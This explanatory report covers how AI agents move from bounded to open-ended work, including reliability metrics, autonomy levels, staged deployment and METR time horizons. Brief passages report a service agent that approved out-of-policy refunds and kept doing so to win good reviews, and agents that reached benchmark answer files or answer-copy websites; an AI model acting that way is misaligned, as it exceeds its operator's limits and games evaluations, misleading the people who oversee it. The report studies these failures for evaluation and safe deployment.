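# Moving AI agents from bounded to open-ended tasks: reliability, autonomy levels and staged deployment

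## What separates a bounded task from an open-ended one, and capability from reliability?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment system. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run office procedures. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models. Automated tests can check much of the work in software engineering.

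Much of the work people would like to hand over to agents is open-ended. Planning a marketing campaign or looking after a customer relationship involves goals that nobody has fully written down, and the results can take months to judge. Developers and their customers want to know whether agents can become dependable at such work, and how to expand an agent's duties without discovering its weaknesses through a serious failure.

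### The loop of model, tools and results

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) includes both OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Willison (2025), a software developer, heard a shorter definition at an Anthropic workshop, "models using tools in a loop". OpenAI's definition requires independence, but the loop definition doesn't specify how closely a person supervises the agent, so it covers both agents that ask before every action and agents that never ask.

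A control program, the harness, runs the loop. In *Sapien* (2026), a paper on security policies for agents, the harness gives the model the task and the record of earlier tool calls and their results, and the model outputs either the next tool call or a signal that the task is complete. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The harness sends the model the message, the refund policy and a list of tools. The model outputs a call to look up the order, and the harness runs the lookup and adds the price and date to the record. The model then outputs a refund request, a question for the customer or a closing reply.

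According to Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the model needs the result of each action to judge its progress. Developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the steps in advance and the model only fills in each one. Workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks, while agents suit problems whose steps nobody can foresee.

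The model only outputs requests, which the harness carries out, so a company can block an action in the harness regardless of what the model requests. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends enforcing human approval in the harness where possible, because the model may not follow a rule that exists only in the prompt.

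### Five properties of a task

A bounded task has a stated goal, a limited set of actions, a definite end and a known test of success. In an open-ended task, the agent must work out for itself part of the goal, the method or the test of success, often with slow or unclear feedback. Many tasks fall between the two, because five properties can vary independently: how fully the goal is stated, whether success can be checked, how quickly feedback comes, how many actions the agent may take, and whether mistakes can be undone.

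*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test problems, gives a rough test of whether a description states its goal completely. Two experts each write a checking program from the description alone, and any solution that passes one program should also pass the other. "Refund any order reported broken within 30 days" nearly meets this standard, but "Treat the customer fairly" does not. The second is what *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) calls an ill-defined task, meaning that its goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are under-specified or open to interpretation.

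A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check automatically and efficiently, such as code with tests or a formal proof. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) contrasts such tasks with those that depend on taste or creativity, where developers must rely on human feedback or another model's ratings. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of task: those whose input fixes the answer, those where a checker needs further context, and those with no efficient check at all. In handling a refund, for example, a program can compare the amount with the order price, and it can confirm the damage if the customer supplies a photograph, but no program can settle whether the company behaved generously. Even code is only partly verifiable, and Anthropic still considers human review crucial for judging whether a working solution fits the wider system.

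Even when a task's result can be checked, the check may come late. A sales forecast has an exact right answer, but nobody knows it until the end of the quarter. By contrast, a coding agent can run its tests, read the failures and try again within one session.

An agent's range of actions depends mostly on its tools. IMDA contrasts an agent that can only read a database with one that can also write to it. Computer-use agents have the widest range. They control a screen, mouse and keyboard and can do anything there that a person could.

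Some of those actions are easy to reverse. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can move it, but it can't take back an email sent to an outside party. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with two general examples: engineers can roll back a coding agent's change to stored code, but not a command that an agent has already executed in an industrial chemical process. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of almost a million tool calls in its own sample as apparently irreversible, although it used a Claude model to classify them, and the model had no information about what happened downstream.

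Reversibility is deliberately left out of both definitions because how open-ended a task is doesn't determine how much harm a mistake can do. Inventing slogans in a private document is open-ended and nearly harmless. Wiring a stated sum to a stated account is about as bounded as a task can be, but a mistake may be permanent. The agent needs more or less judgement depending on the goal and the test of success, while the harm from bad judgement depends on the range of actions available and the chance of undoing them.

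People can also make the same activity more bounded. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes a procedure for turning open-ended desktop work into automatically scored exercises. A generator proposes realistic user goals, a filter removes trivial ones, and the system then extends its checking software where necessary and packages the files each exercise needs. Because what counts as done is settled before the agent starts, a good score is evidence that the agent can carry out work, but much weaker evidence that it can decide what the work should be. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on training a computer-use model, restores a little of the missing difficulty. In some of its exercises, a simulated user holds a necessary fact and reveals it only if the agent asks. That fact already exists, however, whereas a real customer may not yet have decided what they want.

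Whether a task is open-ended is a separate question from how long it takes. The five-word request "Make this game more fun" might take an afternoon, but *Good Benchmarks* rejects it because any grading would be subjective. Some Qwen-CUA exercises send an agent back and forth among applications, files and services in a long sequence of phases, yet a program can verify the end of every phase. Length can also refer to either the time a person would need or the time the agent runs. Anthropic cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, which measures the tasks' difficulty in human time. In actual use of Anthropic's coding agent around the start of 2026, only about one uninterrupted stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes.

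### Capability, reliability, autonomy and permission

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it does those things, and how limited the harm is when it fails. The two can differ widely. If an agent has probability *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.6 and *k* = 5, these chances are 99% and 8%.

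On a verifiable task, a developer can run all five attempts and keep one that passes. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* stresses that correct solutions may exist among a model's outputs, but a verifier is needed to pick them out. Open-ended work usually lacks a verifier, and an agent that has already sent money can't discard that attempt and try again.

An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. Imagine two refund agents that each handle 90% of cases correctly. One fails on every order in a foreign currency and no others, while the other fails at random. A company can send foreign-currency orders to a clerk and use the first agent for the rest, but someone would have to check everything the second agent does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this way of thinking from aviation and nuclear engineering.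 It treats reliability as independent of capability, so a modest system can be highly reliable within its limits and a very capable one can be unreliable.

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding or approving, and several scales divide it into levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's level is a design decision made by its developers. Its example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs all day in the background with nobody watching. That agent can do very little but has a great deal of autonomy, while a far more capable agent that must consult its user before each action has almost none.

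Permission is what the organisation deploying an agent authorises it to do. It differs from capability, which is what the agent is able to do, and from autonomy. IMDA describes one software agent that may search and read any file on its own initiative but cannot change anything. Another may browse the web and modify files, but only with human approval or by following a fixed procedure. The second agent has wider permission but less autonomy.

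Zheng and colleagues describe a system at ExxonMobil that repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data, and it shows how capability, reliability, permission and autonomy differ. The system is capable of locating gaps, diagnosing their cause and launching repair jobs. It is less reliable over long chains of reasoning, so the engineers limit each component to three or four steps. It has permission to launch repair jobs, which can corrupt data for other systems if they go wrong, but its autonomy is limited because a supervisor approves consequential actions. The company judged the system technically able to run such workflows unsupervised but deployed it one autonomy level lower. It could also restrict the system to making recommendations without changing the model.

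### A refund agent in four stages

Consider a retailer that introduces a customer-service agent and gives it more to do over time. The underlying model could be the same throughout.

| Stage | Instruction | What takes effect without approval | Test of success | Typical wait for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Draft a reply to this refund request | Nothing | An employee accepts or corrects the draft | Minutes |
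| Capped refunds | Refund valid claims of up to $200 | Refunds under the cap | The payment matches the written policy | Days, at the next audit |
| Whole accounts | Resolve whatever this customer asks | Refunds, credits, plan changes, cancellations | Policy covers single actions; their combined effect needs judgement | Weeks, often until the next bill |
| Open brief | Keep customers happy | Anything the account tools allow | None agreed; reviews and renewals stand in for one | Months |

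When an agent only drafts emails, the employee who presses "send" is the main safeguard. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) uses a similar email agent as an example, with an approval step after the agent writes each message. Removing that check could cause harm even if the agent couldn't move money. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, describes how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after flying.

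The move to capped refunds changes what the agent may do but not its goal. In the forum post *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a developer building such an agent for online shops planned a hard limit of $200 or the order value, an automatic pause after a run of errors, and a receipt for every action. The cap on each refund does not limit the total, so a thousand wrongful refunds of $200 would still cost $200,000. The automatic pause can limit the total by stopping the agent after several errors in a row.

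When an agent handles a whole account, its actions begin to interact. A credit and a cancellation may each be correct, yet together they may cause the customer to lose a discount. Policy still determines most individual steps, and the customer still says what they want, but the agent now chooses the sequence of steps, and some sequences are hard to reverse.

The final step may require no new tools. Someone edits the instruction, the harness enforces the same limits, and the task becomes open-ended because nobody has said what "happy" means or what the company would refuse to give up for it. Anthropic recommends customer support as a use for agents partly because firms can count resolved cases, and that count works tolerably well for capped refunds. Under the open brief, it only approximates the goal, and an agent can raise the count without serving the goal. Todd, in *AI Failures Happen When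 No One is Looking*, relays a CNBC report of a service agent that approved a refund outside company policy, received a good review, and went on approving such refunds for weeks to get more good reviews. Future Humanism attributes the case to IBM and adds that the customer had talked the agent into the first refund. Both accounts are second-hand and neither names the company involved, so they illustrate the mechanism better than they show how often it occurs.

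### Widening the envelope

The retailer's sequence is a staged deployment if the retailer widens the agent's tasks or permissions in steps and takes each step only when evidence from the previous one supports it. At every stage the agent has an operating envelope, which is the set of tasks, tools, data and conditions within which it may work. For capped refunds, the envelope might be domestic orders, claims under $200, customers with no fraud flag, and at most 50 refunds a day.

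An envelope can also differ by task within a single deployment. IMDA reports that the software company Dayos scored its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, and Dayos will reconsider some of those only after new safeguards have proved effective in real use.

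A gate is the evidence required before an agent moves to the next stage. Cheng and colleagues want that evidence to demonstrate reliability, alignment and operational safety. For the retailer, the gate between drafting refunds and issuing capped ones might be three months in which employees corrected the amount in fewer than one draft in a thousand. Zheng and colleagues also expect an organisation to withdraw permissions when conditions change, even if the agent's capability has not.

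The main dispute is whether agents that do well on bounded tasks can become reliable enough for open-ended ones, and how quickly to expand what they are allowed to do in the meantime. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, and *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of the field, describes current agents as far from trustworthy digital workers. In February 2026, Anthropic, which sells agents, concluded from its usage data that people give models less autonomy than the models can handle.

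## How is an agent's reliability measured, and how reliable are agents now?

Running a test several times shows whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails at random. If two agents, one of each kind, both average 80% over eight runs, the predictable one will succeed every time on 80% of the tasks and the erratic one on about 17% (0.8^8). If one success in eight attempts is enough, the predictable agent still scores 80%, but the erratic one scores almost 100%.

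Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, and pass@k is the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent runs has a pass^8 of about 43% (0.9^8) and a pass@8 of almost 100%. Pass@k is the useful measure for a programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works, but a retailer whose agent pays out money on every attempt needs pass^k.

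*WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents that talk to users, sets out the usual way to estimate pass^k. If an agent succeeds on *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if four of five runs succeed, both runs succeeded in six of the ten possible pairs, so pass^2 is 0.6. The overall score is the average over all tasks. Raising the overall success rate to the power *k* underestimates pass^k when some tasks are harder than others.

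Assuming that failures fall evenly across tasks can greatly understate an agent's reliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Programs then checked the company's records for wrong, missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs, and its pass^20, the share of tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded, was 47.5%. If its failures had fallen evenly across the tasks, pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Opus 5 was therefore dependable on nearly half the tasks, and a company that could identify them in advance could safely hand over much more work than the average suggests.

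Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89.4% of the tasks, but succeeded in all 20 (pass^20) on only 10.9%. Its average success rate of 51.7% was 15 points below that of Opus 5, while its pass^20 was 37 points below. Failures were also hard to spot, because many failed runs ended cleanly after making valid changes to the records.

### The Princeton study's twelve metrics

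Repeated runs under identical conditions don't show what happens when a customer rewords a request, whether an agent can detect its own failures, or how much damage those failures do. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University proposed twelve reliability metrics that also cover these questions. Each metric is scored from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What earns a high score |
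|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by type | Runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by order | Runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Runs use similar amounts of money, time and computation |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools time out or return errors |
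| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to 1 on successes and 0 on failures |
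| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | Violations, when they happen, are minor |

In the study's final version, the outcome consistency of a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The agent's score is the average over all tasks. Consistent failure gets the full score by design, because a company can work around a weakness that never varies.

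To measure calibration, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and sorted the answers into bins. The formula is

*P*_cal = 1 − Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) · |*ȳ*_b − *c̄*_b|

where *n*_b is the number of tasks in bin *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, *ȳ*_b is the share of tasks in the bin that succeeded, and *c̄*_b is the average confidence in the bin. An agent that is 90% confident about everything and succeeds 55% of the time scores 0.65.

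An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help decide which results to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and the study subtracts it from 1.

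Each robustness metric is accuracy under a disturbance divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation, and harm severity is measured only on tasks that had a violation. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but serious failure.

### Tests, models and corrections

The researchers used two existing tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and combine several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, a simulated airline customer makes a request to the agent, such as a cancellation or a new booking, and a program compares the final database with the correct one. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the other 26.

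Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where the provider allowed it. For the robustness tests, they had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They also gave tool calls a 20% probability of failing and changed details such as field names and date formats. GPT-4o judged whether agents had broken rules and how seriously.

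The February preprint by Rabanser and colleagues covered 14 models released over 18 months. The final version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The new models are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The final version also corrects two problems described in detail on the study's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. One was that the original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs had the same result, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. In their February announcement, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan used that formula and reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. Those figures are effectively the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed,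 so they aren't comparable with the newer scores.

Agents could also reach the answers to GAIA questions. The correct answer sat in a file the agent could open, file paths revealed the name of the test, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team closed all three routes.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The table gives final-version scores for three models, as the dashboard showed them in late November 2026.

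| Model and release date | Test | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | GAIA | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GAIA | 33.2% | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
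| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Rabanser and colleagues found that, across all the models, accuracy rose steadily, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in more ways.

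Consistency improved least. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways of solving a problem, which makes their runs vary more. Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to technical faults, but some still performed worse when an instruction was reworded.

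Calibration improved markedly, particularly in Claude models, but discrimination (how well a model's confidence separates successes from failures) did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some recent models. On τ-bench, most models' discrimination was no better than chance. Newer models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

According to the dashboard's summary, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, but the individual scores for GPT-5.5 show a small improvement. Princeton University's *Agent* page gives GPT-5.5 an overall reliability score of 0.79 on GAIA, against 0.72 for the basic version of GPT-5.2 in Princeton University's *Benchmark* table. Most of the gain came from robustness. Consistency rose by only 0.02, although accuracy nearly doubled.

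### Models released since May 2026

As of late November, the Princeton team's dashboard had no model newer than May 2026, and *HAL*, the team's wider leaderboard, has paused adding new models. Evidence on later models comes from other tests, which mostly measure only whether agents can repeat a success.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026) tested coding agents on tasks that experts had written for unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks but on all five runs for only 9. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 36 and 15. Of the tasks each agent solved at least once, Opus 5.5 solved about a fifth on every run and Astra about two fifths, so Opus 5.5 was less consistent even though its average score was slightly higher.

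The gap is much smaller on some well-specified work. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents made long sequences of calls to other software, with each call depending on earlier ones. The leading models' rate of succeeding on all five attempts was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below their average success rate. For GPT-5.4 mini, the difference was 26.3 points. When only the best of five attempts counted, all 19 models scored between 85% and 92%, so retries hid nearly all the difference between them.

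*OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming inside a game engine, found that success rates were about 31 points lower when models had to succeed in all five attempts rather than at least one. Ranking the models by average success gave nearly the same order as ranking them by success in all five attempts, with a correlation of 0.90. Average success is therefore often a fair way to compare models' reliability, but it is a poor measure of how reliable each model is.

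Some failures are so consistent that trying again would not fix most of them, as *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) found on tasks where the agent had to divert from the expected course. It gave 13 agents three attempts at each multi-stage analytical task. In this category, 11 of the 13 got no task right on all three attempts, and the best did so on about one task in nine.

In these results, the best models have nearly closed the gap on structured software calls, but it remains wide in difficult programming. Without new Princeton scores, we can't tell on a like-for-like basis whether calibration, discrimination and robustness have improved in the models of autumn 2026.

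### Are the metrics independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically produce higher reliability, but they only partly succeeded. Claude 3 Haiku answered 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 matched that of agents that answered around 70% correctly, because it failed consistently. On τ-bench, Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a robustness score of 0.98, but the model's accuracy was only 20.5%, the equivalent of about five tasks, so its performance had little room to fall.

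At the other end of the scale, high accuracy guarantees high consistency. An agent that succeeds on 99% of runs has an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, however its failures are distributed. The researchers accept that a perfect agent would be trivially consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that harder tests will keep replacing the ones agents master.

Predictability depends on accuracy more directly. If an agent always reports 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.25 to 0.85, even though it has learned nothing about its own limits. The dashboard's overall predictability score equals its Brier-based score, which can also rise with accuracy alone. For an agent that always claims complete certainty, that score equals its accuracy. Some of the improvement in predictability on τ-bench, from 0.38 for Claude 3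 Haiku to 0.84 for GPT-5.5, therefore probably comes from higher accuracy rather than better self-knowledge.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how improvement is measured. From the lowest-ranked to the highest-ranked agent on the dashboard, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability looks almost flat by comparison, partly because even a very weak agent scores near 0.7. But the top agent is 70% closer than the lowest-ranked one to perfect accuracy and 58% closer to perfect reliability, so reliability still lags, but by much less than a chart of the raw scores suggests.

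A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked for an analysis of how strongly the twelve metrics correlate, since the overall score may count the same quality twice. The reviewer also objected to equal weights, because a bank would care far more about serious harm than about variable running costs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton metrics but rejects a combined score. It recommends that firms set a minimum for each metric before testing begins. That seems the better use of the framework, because strong robustness then can't make up for poor discrimination.

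Separate reliability measures may also stay useful after a test becomes too easy. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of them to five versions of OpenAI's coding agent on CORE-Bench. Accuracy no longer separated the best agents on that benchmark, but the paper argues that reliability still could.

### What two tests can establish

Every GAIA question has one short answer that a program can check, although Rabanser and colleagues describe GAIA as open-ended because agents browse the web. The goal and the criterion for success are fixed, so the agent chooses only its method. Neither test involves vague goals or feedback that takes months, so the low GAIA scores are at most a hint of how agents would perform on tasks that do. The two tests also differ in difficulty and in the harness the agents used, and either difference could explain part of the contrast in results.

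The clean version of τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between runs, differences between tasks and uncertainty about the estimate. Running the same 26 tasks another hundred times would measure the agent's behaviour on those tasks precisely, but would provide no information about how it handles other airline customers' requests.

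Many published scores rest on a single run, which can't show which tasks an agent passes consistently. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time.

Grading errors can make an agent look unreliable as well as inaccurate. The preprint's version of Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page shows 51.6% accuracy and 0.76 overall reliability on the original 50 airline tasks. On the 26 clean tasks, Princeton University recorded 67.7% and 0.81 for the same agent. Both reliability scores use the older consistency formula. Predictability rose most, from 0.65 to 0.78. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency rose only from 0.67 to 0.70, so grading errors do not account for the variation between runs.

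The trajectory metrics are the easiest to dispute. If a coding agent sometimes writes the tests first and sometimes the program, and the result is right either way, few users will care. Li and colleagues' business test deliberately accepts any sequence of actions that leaves the records correct. But order matters when something may interrupt the work. If an agent charges a card before checking the stock and is then interrupted, the customer can end up paying for an item that isn't available. Auditors can also more easily follow an agent that works the same way each time.

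Rabanser and colleagues accept that varied paths can help an agent get around obstacles, and they let users leave these metrics out. Without them, GPT-5.5's consistency on GAIA would still be about 0.61, because its outcomes and costs varied as much as its paths.

### The standard set by aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At the strictest level of the international standard for industrial safety systems, the probability of a dangerous failure must be below 1 in 100,000, according to Rabanser and colleagues. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and calculate the probability and consequences of each. A reactor's protection system must respond identically whenever conditions call for a shutdown.

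GPT-5.5 fails about one τ-bench task in five, but most of those failures are nowhere near catastrophic, so comparing that rate directly with aviation would be unfair. Comparing severe failures would be fairer, but tests of this size can't measure how often they happen. If an agent had no severe failures in 130 attempts (five runs of 26 tasks), its true rate of severe failure could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent runs. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts without a severe failure.

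Rabanser and colleagues think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stop mattering. An agent that handles 1,000 cases a day has a 37% chance of getting through a day without an error at 99.9% accuracy, and a 99% chance at 99.999%. The researchers don't believe a straight-line projection of the study's trend, which would bring agents to perfect reliability in three years. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

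Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. To calculate this probability, engineers must know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will work in. A retailer can specify all three reasonably well for an agent that refunds domestic orders under $200. If an agent is told to "keep customers happy", nobody has defined failure, so its failure rate can't be measured or compared with an aircraft's.

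## How does success fall as tasks get longer, and how fast is the limit moving?

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail than a short one. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of completing all *n* steps is *p*^*n*. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. To complete a 100-step task 90% of the time, an agent must succeed at about 99.9% of steps. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k, except that *n* counts the steps within one attempt.

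However, steps are rarely independent. Suppose a refund agent makes no mistakes on domestic orders but gets only half its steps right on foreign-currency orders, which make up a tenth of the total. It averages 95% of steps correct but completes about 90% of 20-step cases, because all its mistakes fall on the same few orders. Repairing mistakes also raises the completion rate. An agent that makes a mistake at 5% of steps but notices and repairs half of those mistakes completes about 60% of 20-step tasks.

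Some mistakes do no damage at first but make later steps harder. A coding agent that chooses a poor database design may struggle with everything it builds on top, and so do worse on the whole project than its success rate on separate steps would suggest. Nobody can tell from the formula which of these effects will matter most, so METR gives agents whole tasks of different lengths and measures how often they succeed.

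### How METR calculates a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and has kept the same basic method since.

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. Its methods page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience. They work from the same instructions as the agents, generally with the same tools. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study from the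 University of California, Berkeley, puts the usual number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's value instead.

Each agent then attempts every task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text the model can process. A program scores the results, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

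Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* · log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. A higher *α* means better odds at every task length, and *β* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

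Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its odds of success rose from even to four to one when tasks were a quarter as long, so doubling a task's length roughly halved the odds. On that curve, it would complete about a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour ones. GPT-5's two horizons were further apart, at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to METR figures relayed in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

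A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

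METR also counts only work that can't easily be split into separate pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task. Debugging a complex system can be a long task because each repair reveals new problems. The human times come from people new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. An employee who already knew the project could finish sooner.

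### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best agents. Its January update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number estimated to take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of those 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* still described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents could already do almost all of it. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

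METR published a new version on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on public models' ability to speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones. Agents did much worse on the tasks that depended on judgement.

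Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

| Published | Task suite | Doubling time | Example of a time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
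| March 2025 | 170 tasks | About 7 months, 2019–2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 59 minutes |
| January 2026 | 228 tasks | 131 days (about 4.3 months), since 2023 | Claude Opus 4.5: 5 hours 20 minutes |
| November 2026 | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks | About 3.6 months | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |

Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven months. It's less clear that growth has accelerated since January, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within METR's 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the January doubling time. METR had also already calculated a doubling time of 89 days when counting only models released since 2024.

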